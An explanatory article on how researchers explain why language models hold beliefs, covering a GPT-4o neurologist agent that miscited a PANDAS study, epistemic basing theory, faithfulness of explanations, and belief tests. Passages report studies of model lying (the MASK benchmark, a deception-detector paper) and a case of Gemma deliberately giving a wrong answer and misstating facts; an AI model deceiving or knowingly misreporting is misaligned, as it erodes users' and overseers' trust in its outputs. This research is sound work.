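# Explaining why a language model holds a belief: generated justifications, traceable outputs and post-hoc checks

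## The question of why a model believes something

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain their answers when asked, usually at once and in well-written prose. But the stated reason may have played no part in producing the answer. Researchers who want to know why a model believes something mostly ask it for a justification, trace the answer back to a source, or test the stated reason afterwards.

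A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. What the model computes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The weights normally stay fixed while the model answers, but its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each next word, change with the text. Developers usually follow the initial training with fine-tuning, a shorter round on chosen examples or feedback that changes the weights further, for example so that the model follows instructions or declines certain requests. Many recent models write out some working before they answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. An agent is a language model that a surrounding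 program runs over many steps to carry out a task, often with a memory, tools or other agents it can communicate with.

To say that a model believes a claim is to say that it takes the claim to be true to some degree, and that this shows across many different questions and decisions. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but the question "why does it believe this?" is ambiguous regardless of who is right.

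### The neurologist and the 2008 study

*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated clinic in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the doctors. The invented patient is a child who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, separation anxiety and changed handwriting after a recent infection. The case fits PANDAS, a proposed illness in which a streptococcal infection sets off an autoimmune reaction that causes psychiatric symptoms. Medical specialties have argued for decades over whether infections can do this.

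The researchers told one agent to act as a paediatric neurologist and asked it whether an infection was a plausible cause. The agent was sceptical, and most of its reasons were reasonable: infections are too common for anyone to infer a cause from them, an abrupt onset does not by itself define a new syndrome, and most neurologists want to see a specific antibody or a well-controlled trial. But it repeatedly cited a 2008 study by Roger Kurlan and colleagues as refuting the infection hypothesis. According to Moore and colleagues, the study does not support that claim.

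Kurlan's team followed patients who met the criteria for PANDAS, along with a comparison group, and found symptom flare-ups that had no link to a strep infection. This is a reason to doubt that strep causes most flare-ups, but it doesn't rule strep out. The team concluded that these patients form a subgroup whose symptoms strep can worsen, and that other events may also play a part. The agent made an easy mistake when it turned "often not strep" into "not infection" in its answer.

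### Four answers to one question

One possible explanation for the agent's doubt that an infection made the child ill is its prompt, which includes the child's medical record, the laboratory results, the conversation with the parent, any articles the researchers supplied, and the instructions that set up the role. Moore and colleagues print their instructions for the paediatrician agent, which name the 2008 study, summarise it as finding no correlation between strep and tic flares in children with Tourette's syndrome, and add that it "Reinforces your caution." The paper does not print the neurologist's instructions. If they contained a similar line, the agent was repeating its prompt. If they did not, the citation came from the model's weights. A reader of the paper can't tell which, and this matters in practice because anyone can edit a prompt in a minute, but nobody can change a model's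 training that easily.

Another kind of answer identifies the other beliefs on which this one relies. Moore, Kim and colleagues (2026), in the published version of *Ask WhAI*, summarise the neurologist's rationale as the maxim that correlation is not causation. With the added demand for an antibody or a trial, the scepticism about this child follows from general views about what counts as proof. People usually want this kind of answer when they ask each other why. Whether the answer is given by or about a model, it implies that if the scepticism depends on the demand for an antibody, it should weaken once someone persuades the agent that such an antibody exists. If the scepticism stays exactly as strong, the demand was not needed to support it.

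A third kind of answer is historical and identifies what in training produced the belief. Sceptical readings of the 2008 study were in print soon after it appeared. *Whither PANDAS?*, Jenson's commentary on that study and a companion one, called the role of strep in setting off flare-ups "minor". NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians, reported that two recent studies added "considerable doubt" to the idea that strep precipitates most episodes. A model that learned from many passages like these could easily come to associate the study strongly with the word "refuted" and lose the qualifier "most". Nothing shows that GPT-4o learned from these two pages in particular, but they are the sort of text that would have this effect. Fine-tuning could also have contributed, for instance if it rewarded answers that cite a source over answers that do not.

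Finally, the question can be about the computation. The model computed a very large number of activations between the prompt and the word "Kurlan", and a full account would identify which of them carried the information that the speaker is a neurologist, which made a sceptical verdict more likely, and which retrieved the name. Such an account exists for every output, sensible or not, even if no one can work it out.

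All four answers can be true of the same sentence. Training set the weights, the weights determined the computation, and the computation ran on the evidence in the prompt. People who want different answers can still misunderstand each other. The child's parent wants to know the evidence and the beliefs that connect it to the verdict, while an engineer who has to stop the agent from misquoting studies needs to know about the training or the computation.

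### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have worked on a human version of this problem for decades under the name of the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. A person can have a good reason for a belief and yet hold it for some other reason.

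In the survey *Epistemic Reasons II*, a man called Bobby thinks he will be reunited with an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie. If the friend had also written to him with the date of her flight, and he had read the letter but given it no thought, he would have an excellent reason to expect her but would still believe in the reunion because of the cookie. Bondy and Carter give the standard terms for this distinction in *Well-Founded Belief*. Bobby would have propositional justification, which depends on the reasons available to him, but he would lack doxastic justification, which requires that he hold the belief on the basis of good reasons.

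Something can explain a belief without being a reason for it. Bondy and Carter point out that the addictiveness of caffeine may explain why Jane makes coffee every morning, while Jane's own reason is that it wakes her up. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes a parallel case in which a brain lesion makes some groundless beliefs pop into Jessie's head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. The survey calls a person's own reasons "operative reasons", a term it takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

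For a language model, a justification is a statement of considerations that would support a claim, whether or not they influenced the model. An operative reason is a consideration that affected what the model concluded. When the neurologist agent cites the 2008 study, it offers a justification, though a poor one. The citation does not show whether the study was also an operative reason.

The phrase "made a difference" implies a causal theory of basing, which is a disputed position in philosophy, though most theories of basing are causal. On these theories, a belief rests on a reason when the reason brings the belief about or keeps it in place. Causal theories have a well-known problem with freak causes. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but is obviously not his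 evidence for it. Kevin McCain's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tries to avoid this problem by admitting only direct causes. It defines causation in terms of interventions, so that, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. Researchers do something similar when they alter a prompt and observe the answer.

It also becomes complicated when someone holds a belief for two reasons, each of which would be enough alone. Taking one reason away leaves the belief in place, even though the belief did rest on that reason. So if a researcher deleted every mention of the 2008 study and the agent remained just as sceptical, that would not quite prove that the study had played no part in its scepticism.

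Rival theories would lead to different conclusions about the agent. On doxastic theories, a belief rests on a reason when the believer takes the reason to be a good one. The main argument for looking beyond causes is Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer, who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated proof of the man's innocence and sees that it is correct, but the case is so grisly that the proof alone could never have convinced him. Lehrer thought that the proof nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing because the cards alone produce the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists a further account, which appeals to the reasons people would give if asked. Applied to a language model, that account would make the 2008 study a basis of the agent's scepticism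 simply because the agent keeps mentioning it. This would settle by definition what researchers want to test, which is a good reason for them to prefer the causal notion.

Keith Korcz, quoted by Bondy and Carter, distinguishes being justified from giving a justification. Someone may believe something for excellent reasons but be unable to state them, because they are nervous or lack the right concepts. Someone may also believe something for bad reasons and discover only when pressed to defend it that good reasons were available all along. A model that answers first and gives reasons on request could be doing the latter. Its reasons may be sound, and may even support the answer from then on, but they would not show how the model arrived at it.

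It is doubtful that a model's computation counts as a reason for its beliefs. The philosopher Dwayne Moore (2023) argues in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?* that human beliefs cannot be based on brain processing. If he is right, a complete map of a model's activations would explain its output but leave open which considerations, if any, served as its reasons.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

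Computer scientists make a related distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the distinction in much the same form, and adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, because they cannot observe a model's decision-making directly.

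The neurologist agent can supply an example of each. Suppose the word "neurologist" in the prompt was enough to produce its sceptical verdict, so it would have been just as sceptical if the 2008 study had never existed. Then "Kurlan and colleagues refuted this" is an unfaithful explanation, though a plausible one, at least to anyone who has not read the study. A faithful explanation would be that the prompt described the speaker as a neurologist, and neurologists tend to doubt PANDAS in the text the model learned from. That explanation would be thoroughly implausible, because no parent would accept it as grounds for dismissing an infection.

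Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that deleting a comma from a prompt can change a model's answer. An accurate explanation of such a change has to mention the comma, and most readers would take the explanation for a malfunction.

Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a model can give a wrong answer together with an explanation that faithfully reflects how it reached that answer. So the agent's misreading of the 2008 study does not by itself make its explanation unfaithful. If the misreading caused the verdict, the explanation is faithful even though the reason is bad, and the remedy is to correct the misreading. Otherwise, correcting it will change the explanation but not the agent's scepticism.

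Jacovi and Goldberg thought it was dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the program reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it. They also concluded that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one.

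Checking whether an explanation makes its users more successful does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words that decided its answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer.

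*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, because people also explain things to persuade. On this view, developers who train a system to sound convincing have made an ethical choice. That seems right when users cannot check the explanation by other means, which is the case for most users of language models.

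Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened inside the model, so every explanation fails a strict yes-or-no test. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### Three families of method

Moore and colleagues sort earlier work on explaining the reasoning of single models into justification generation, output traceability and post-hoc alignment checks. They do not define these labels, and the published version of their paper has a looser list that also includes replay and message editing. The original division is still useful because the methods are meant to give different answers to "why".

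In justification generation, a researcher asks the neurologist agent why it gave its answer, or reads the reasoning trace it wrote before answering. The result is a self-explanation, the model's own account in natural language. It is meant to identify the evidence in the prompt and the other beliefs that connect this evidence to the verdict. This is by far the easiest method, but by itself it doesn't guarantee that the considerations in the justification led the model to its answer.

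Output traceability means tracing an answer back to a source outside the answer. In the neurologist example, a researcher could search the prompt and the simulation's logged steps for the first mention of the 2008 study, to check whether the study was part of the evidence given to the model. If it appears in neither, that suggests the model relied on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights without consulting a document. The researcher then has to look for the training texts that the knowledge came from, and will be explaining the belief by the model's training rather than by the evidence it was given.

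Post-hoc alignment checks test a stated reason after the agent has answered. "Alignment" here most naturally means agreement between the stated reason and the one that produced the answer, not the wider sense of making AI systems share human aims. These checks usually use a counterfactual, which is an altered version of the input. For example, a tester can remove the study from the prompt, or replace it with one that finds the opposite, and see whether the agent changes its verdict. Like a self-explanation, this kind of check concerns the evidence and the supporting beliefs, but it tests whether they affected the verdict. Other checks examine the computation by comparing the stated reason with the model's activations.

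## What it means for a language model to hold a belief

Asking for a justification, tracing a source and checking a stated reason all start from something the model wrote. But a single sentence is weak evidence that the model believes what it wrote. If it doesn't, even a perfect account of the sentence would explain only why the model wrote it.

### Why one assertion is not enough

The neurologist agent in *Ask WhAI* wrote that it doubted the infection hypothesis, but it might have been guessing. The program that runs a model usually picks each word partly at random, so a model that gives "yes" and "no" almost equal probability still prints one of them, and the transcript looks the same as if the model had been certain.

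*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described itself snapping to attention with its eyes locked on his. This looks like a model writing fiction, so the assurance may not express what the model believes. When the researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all except Gemma, a smaller model, rated most of them far less plausible than prompts from real developers. The researchers admit that the question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were.

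Sometimes a prompt seems to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, Gemini was sincerely mistaken when it claimed to be Qwen.

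An answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In another of their examples, the user asks Gemma a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so to disrupt the user's goal, so the letter isn't evidence of which answer Gemma believes is right. The format of a question also affected the agents in *Ask WhAI*.

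People get around such problems with animals by considering what the animals want. If a dog wants food and walks to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food in the kitchen. As Smith and colleagues point out, this works because we have a fair idea of what dogs want, whereas a model's goals, if it has any, are as uncertain as its beliefs. We also can't compare a chatbot's statements with its other behavior, because all it does is write. Agents that run code or use other tools offer more evidence.

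### Asking more than once

One way to test for a belief is to ask again in different words and check what else the model accepts. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, using models of about 100 million weights, which are tiny by current standards. The models had been fine-tuned to answer factual questions or to judge statements true or false. They gave the same answer to a reworded question 69.5% of the time on one dataset and only 25.8% on another.

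Hase and colleagues also tested logical consistency. If a model accepts that a viper is a vertebrate, it should accept that a viper has a brain, and on pairs like this the models got the second statement right 85.6% of the time. But a model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that it is a vertebrate, and the models did so only 16.5% of the time. The higher figure may therefore overstate their consistency, since a model can learn both facts about vipers without learning that one follows from the other. On the first dataset, 91.8% of initially correct answers stayed the same after rewording, compared with 61.4% of incorrect ones. Hase and colleagues concluded that their models had belief-like qualities to only a limited extent. Their belief graphs, which map how changing one answer changes others, belong with the methods in the next section.

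*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying, which requires a test for belief because a model can only lie about something if it believes otherwise. It defines a belief as the model's answer to a factual question when it is not under pressure to lie, provided that the answer agrees with its answers to related questions. The researchers ask neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions. Another language model then classifies the position each reply takes, and counts phrases like "some people say" as taking no position. If the replies conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief and do not count its statements as lies. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, which suggests that the poor results of 2021 were partly due to the models' small size.

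The next step in MASK is more doubtful. After using neutral questions to find a belief, the researchers put the model under pressure, for example by giving it a role with something to hide, and count a contradiction of that belief as a lie. This assumes that the model still holds the belief under pressure. Ren and colleagues tried to protect this assumption by leaving out obvious fiction and prompts that claim new evidence, but the secret service prompt comes from MASK, and Gemini's reply to it reads like fiction.

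Five replies on one topic are still only assertions, and a belief also affects what someone does. Someone who believes it will rain says so when asked, takes an umbrella and moves the picnic indoors.

### When a pattern amounts to a belief

Interpretationists hold that a pattern of this wider kind is all there is to having a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The view draws heavily on Daniel Dennett, who remarked that one could call a raccoon's state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead of a belief, but would still reason about the raccoon in exactly the same way.

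One objection to interpretationism is that a machine might behave correctly for the wrong sort of reason. Ned Block imagined a machine, known as Blockhead, that looks up every reply in an enormous table. It would be as predictable as a believer, yet most people hesitate to say that it believes anything. Interpretationists can accept that Blockhead has beliefs, or they can reply that real models do not work like this. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, supports the second reply by arguing that memorisation and table look-up cannot explain some of what these models do. But an interpretationist who relies on this argument has conceded that a model's inner workings matter to whether it has beliefs.

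On the representational view, a belief requires an internal state that stands for the claim. By Yetman's criteria, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. He leaves open whether such states are beliefs.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which is a matter of degree. They look inside the model because they thought its behaviour gave too little evidence of belief. A person who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely, but this test doesn't work on a language model because it can't be paid. Their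 main tool is a probe, a small separate program that predicts from some of the model's activations whether the model takes a sentence to be true.

Accuracy requires that the probe's readings be mostly true on settled questions, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. A probe can meet this requirement without tracking truth, because the true sentences in any usable test set are also likely to be the ones that are easy to verify online, and the probe may have picked up on that instead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%.

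Coherence requires that a sentence get the same reading when it is reworded and the opposite reading when it is negated. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the two claims should get opposite readings. Coherence is not sufficient for belief, because a reading that tracks what most Westerners believe can be nearly as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

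Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the activations work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise researchers could not trust a probe on questions whose answers they don't already know. There is some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern of activations that marks truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

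Use requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone asks a model what to take out in the rain. If a researcher pushed its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence that it had been using the representation. This standard matters most for explanation, because a representation that the model never uses can't be a reason for any of its outputs.

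But a system can show a regular pattern of behavior without representing that pattern internally. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program doesn't need to represent "discovered attack", because its search through possible moves can produce each one afresh. If beliefs are like this, a probe may find nothing even though predictions based on them succeed. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief do not require internal representations, but they defend their standards as suited to systems whose internals researchers can read and alter. They doubt that talking about beliefs would be very helpful if no representation met those standards.

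*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is too quick to conclude that models have beliefs from the claim that they know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Knowing something does involve believing it, but people can learn from things that know nothing, such as a dictionary or animal tracks in the snow.

They don't think that representing the world is enough for belief either, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Someone who believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, but someone who only imagines it is not. In a model that has only learned to predict text, the standard for internal states is whether they help predict the text, including the false parts, so none of them is a belief. Truth can become the standard if the model is fine-tuned with rewards for truthful answers,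 connected to its surroundings by a camera, or trained on text that someone selected because it was true.

One could object that human raters reward what they think is true rather than what is true. Hofweber and colleagues answer that a similar worry applies to people, whose senses may only show them how things appear, and leave the question open. Their theory also has an odd consequence if two developers train models on the same true text and get identical weights, but one chose the text because it was true and the other chose true text by luck. Only the first model would clearly qualify as having beliefs, even though no experiment on the models could tell them apart.

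Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan doubt that language models have beliefs, because a bare language model only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and as a by-product humans came to keep track of the truth, at least some of the time. The reply shows that predicting text is compatible with having beliefs, but showing that any model has them takes evidence. Sceptics also argue, among other things, that a model's words do not connect to the things they are about.

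### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder looked for evidence in behaviour. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. The third drew on social science experiments, and the model judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

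For every case, the researchers collected 16 outputs. Three were reports of likelihood: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among ranges. The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented the same four choices in three ways. For instance, the researchers could tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third, offer it a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise, or tell it that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test. Anyone who simply maximises expected payoff should make the same choice in all three.

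They then fitted a statistical model that gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the language model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. The reported probabilities scatter around z, and a higher z can only make a "yes" decision more likely. The statistical model treats the 16 outputs as independent once z is fixed, so any correlation between them must come from z. To test this, Smolin and Wilder used cases they had left out of the fitting. They estimated z from the three reports to predict the 13 decisions, and from the decisions to predict the reports.

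The predictions were scored by concordance, which is roughly how often they put two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. For the capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The results were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number or making the curves more flexible did not detectably improve the results.

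For decisions with an instructed threshold τ, they used the formula

logit P(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The intercept α captures a general lean towards acting, and the slope β captures how sharply the decision changes as z passes the threshold. Take z = 0.6, a slope of 3 and an intercept of 0. The odds for z are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A threshold of one third has odds of 0.5, which makes the belief's odds three times as high. The slope of 3 turns this into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of about 0.96. At a threshold of three quarters, the odds are 3, so the belief's odds are only half as high. Half cubed is one eighth, which gives a probability of about 0.11. (These values are only for illustration, and the thresholds in the experiment ran from 5% to 33.3%.)

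With the same degree of belief, the model is therefore very likely to act in one situation and unlikely to act in another. Someone who saw only the refusal might conclude that the model's belief had changed.

The formula also predicted decisions in a framing or domain left out of the fitting. These predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but deteriorated for the weaker ones. The weaker models also reacted to the framing itself, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. For the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. This suggests that asking such a model directly is a good way to learn what it believes, at least when it has no reason to hide the answer.

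This strongly supports the interpretationist's claim that belief is a useful notion for capable models, and it casts doubt on the idea that the notion would be of little help without a suitable internal representation. But it covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

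### Whose belief it is

The belief could belong to the base model (the weights that all its conversations share), to a persona such as the neurologist, or to a single instance (the model together with the text of one conversation). Smolin and Wilder compared instances of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases per domain. For each case, the model wrote five reasoning traces, and they independently sampled five probability estimates from each trace. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which trace the model had continued from.

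The models' beliefs shifted as they reasoned, and different runs on the same evidence ended with different beliefs. Evidence from another instance that had reasoned separately usually predicted an instance's answers with some success, but evidence from the same trace generally worked better. The beliefs seem to come partly from the weights and partly from the particular conversation.

This also bears on whether z describes the case more than the model. An elderly patient with high blood pressure looks like a kidney patient to almost anyone, but if the case alone determined z, z would be the same whichever reasoning trace the model had written.

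The experiment did not compare personas. A researcher could test the neurologist agent's scepticism by asking GPT-4o the same questions without the role, or with a different one. If the scepticism disappeared, it would depend on the persona, and the explanation would have to mention the role. If it persisted in every role, GPT-4o's training would be a more likely source.

### What an explanation has to cover

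If a belief shows up in many answers and decisions, an explanation of the belief has to account for many of them at once. Suppose someone claims that the neurologist agent doubts the infection hypothesis because of the 2008 study. The agent should then also give infection a low probability, advise against treatment that only makes sense for an infection, and turn down a bet on infection at modest odds. Taking the study away should weaken all three tendencies, unless the agent has a second reason that is enough by itself.

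An explanation can be completely faithful to one output without explaining any belief. Gemma's wrong letter probably came from the demand for a single letter and its training to refuse dangerous requests, but that does not show what Gemma believes about viruses. Researchers who deliberately train a false claim into a model also have to check that the claim affects more than the sentences they trained on.

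## Justification generation: asking the model for its reasons

When someone asks the neurologist agent why it doubts the infection hypothesis, how much its reasons reveal depends partly on whether it writes them before or after its answer.

### Before or after the answer

If the model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer. It could still be accurate, just as a person can correctly report an earlier thought. But the model can also work backwards from its answer. Suppose it gives "infection" and "not infection" almost equal probability, and random sampling happens to pick "not infection". The model will then probably give reasons against infection, though it might have argued for infection just as fluently if that had been picked. The explanation does show that the model can produce support for the answer, so it must have learned the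 relevant arguments in training, found them in the prompt or worked them out.

If the model reasons before answering, it computes the answer from text that includes the reasoning trace, so the trace can influence the answer. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment it clearly did. But the model can also draw directly on the prompt. The agent might discuss antibodies for three paragraphs even though the word "neurologist" in the prompt was enough to produce its verdict. To find out whether a particular sentence in the trace mattered, someone has to alter it and see whether the answer changes.

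Asking for reasons can also change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that requiring models to explain their predictions can raise or lower their accuracy. So the reasons a model gives when told to think first may not explain the answer it gives when asked for a single word.

Users of commercial chatbots often don't see the trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show them a summary instead, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The summary may leave out the reason that mattered, even if the full trace contains it.

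Developers can also train a model on explanations that people wrote. An early attempt, the e-SNLI dataset of 2018, took pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and added a human explanation for each label. A model trained on such data learns to justify a label as a person would. But the people were explaining why the label is right and knew nothing about the model. If the model picks "contradiction" because the sentences contain a word that often occurs in contradictions, this training still rewards it for giving the human reason.

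### Building a graph of reasons

A model's justification can rest on claims that the model would reject. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Language Models with Rationality* by asking a model for its reasons, then for reasons for those reasons, and checking each time that the model accepted what it had written. Their system, REFLEX, uses Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model that Tafjord and two colleagues had developed earlier to answer questions and break claims into premises.

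Given a multiple-choice question, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and prompts the model to generate premises that would together imply it. For "giraffes give live birth", the premises were that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. REFLEX then prompts the model to judge whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the conclusion, and records the model's confidence in these judgements. It repeats the process for the premises themselves, down to a fixed depth, building a graph backwards from the possible answers. REFLEX also adds the negation of each statement. One rule says that exactly one of the two should be true, and further rules favour choosing exactly one option. The average graph has more than 350 nodes.

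The model also has to generate premises for the wrong options. To support the claim that spiders give live birth, it wrote that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent.

The finished graph may contain contradictions, so a program called a solver looks for the cheapest way to remove them. Switching a statement from true to false, or back, costs as much as the model's confidence in the original label. Leaving a rule broken costs as much as the confidence attached to the rule. The solver therefore minimises

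total cost = Σ (confidence in each switched label) + Σ (confidence in each broken rule)

and REFLEX discards any rules that are still broken at the end.

One of Kassner and colleagues' examples is about what happens when someone heats ice. Here are four statements from its graph with the labels the model gave them (the confidences are invented):

- A: "Heating ice will cause the ice to melt." True, 0.9.
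- B: "Melting will result in a puddle." True, 0.8.
- C: "Heating ice will leave a puddle." False, 0.4.
- D: "Heating ice will not leave a puddle." False, 0.6.

Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.7 in the rule that A and B imply C, and the rule that exactly one of C and D is true has a weight of 1. The original labels break both rules. The solver has 16 combinations of labels to choose from, including these:

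| Labels switched | Cost of switching | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 + 1 | 1.7 |
| C to true | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D to true | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| B to false and D to true | 0.8 + 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

Switching C to true has the lowest penalty of all 16 options, so the system correctly concludes that heating ice leaves a puddle. But if the model had denied C with a confidence of 0.9 and had a confidence of only 0.1 in the rule that A and B imply C, the penalty would be 0.9 for switching C and only 0.7 for switching D. The solver would then keep the denial of the puddle, and REFLEX would discard the rule.

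Before the solver ran, the model accepted both premises and accepted that they imply the conclusion, but denied the conclusion. So a model can write a good argument for a claim, agree with every step, and still not believe the claim.

Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often the system accepted a rule's conclusion when it accepted the rule's premises. On three sets of questions, adding the solver raised consistency from 87.0 to 96.1%, from 88.2 to 95.9%, and from 85.7 to 96.6%. This is not very surprising, because the solver is meant to remove broken rules. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4 to 79.9%, from 74.0 to 75.0%, and from 80.2 to 80.0%.

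They also looked at 50 questions that the system got wrong. In about 30% of them the graph lacked an important rule, and in about 30% the solver failed to correct a false belief. Some of the rules were bad. In one, the model reasoned that because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement, some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

Kassner and colleagues claim that the repaired graph faithfully explains the whole system's answer, because the system reads its answer off the graph. They don't claim that it faithfully explains the language model inside the system. For example, Entailer rated the statement that heated ice leaves a puddle as false. The graph shows that this rating conflicts with other statements Entailer rated as true, but not why Entailer gave it.

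Checking whether the model accepts the premises is still useful, since a premise it rejects is unlikely to be its reason. But the model may accept a premise that had no influence on its belief. On a doxastic theory of basing, accepting the premises and their link to the conclusion might be enough to make them the basis of a belief, but on a causal theory it isn't. REFLEX also counts a single "yes" as a belief, which is a much weaker test than looking for a pattern across many questions and decisions.

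### Making the answer depend on the steps

A developer can also restrict the model's input so that it has to use its stated reasons. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) split the work between several models. The first receives the question and a list of statements, and selects a few by number, so it can't make any up. A second model receives only the selected statements, without the question, and writes a conclusion that follows from them. The system adds this conclusion to the list and repeats the process.

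After each round, another model judges whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, and the question is multiple-choice, that model receives the conclusion and the options, again without the question, and picks the closest match. If the system runs out of rounds, it answers "Unknown".

One question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The list includes the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that more pathways usually mean less congestion. In two steps, the system concludes that more runways at an airport usually mean less congestion, so it chooses the option of adding runways. The system answered 88.1% of a set of logic problems correctly and 78.1% of a set of school science questions.

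This design guarantees that every step starts from the supplied statements or from earlier conclusions. The answer follows from the supplied statements if every inference is also logically correct, which Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge they can't guarantee.

The design also doesn't show why the first model selected those statements. It has seen the question, so it could select statements that lead to an answer it reached on other grounds. The last model sees all the options, so it may sometimes be able to pick the right one from general knowledge, although this is harder without the question.

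*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) has the model write an explanation, then tests whether an executor can follow it. The explanation must be a procedure that omits intermediate values and the final answer. The executor, which combines GPT-4o-mini with tools such as an arithmetic solver, gets the procedure but not the original problem, and tries to reach the correct answer.

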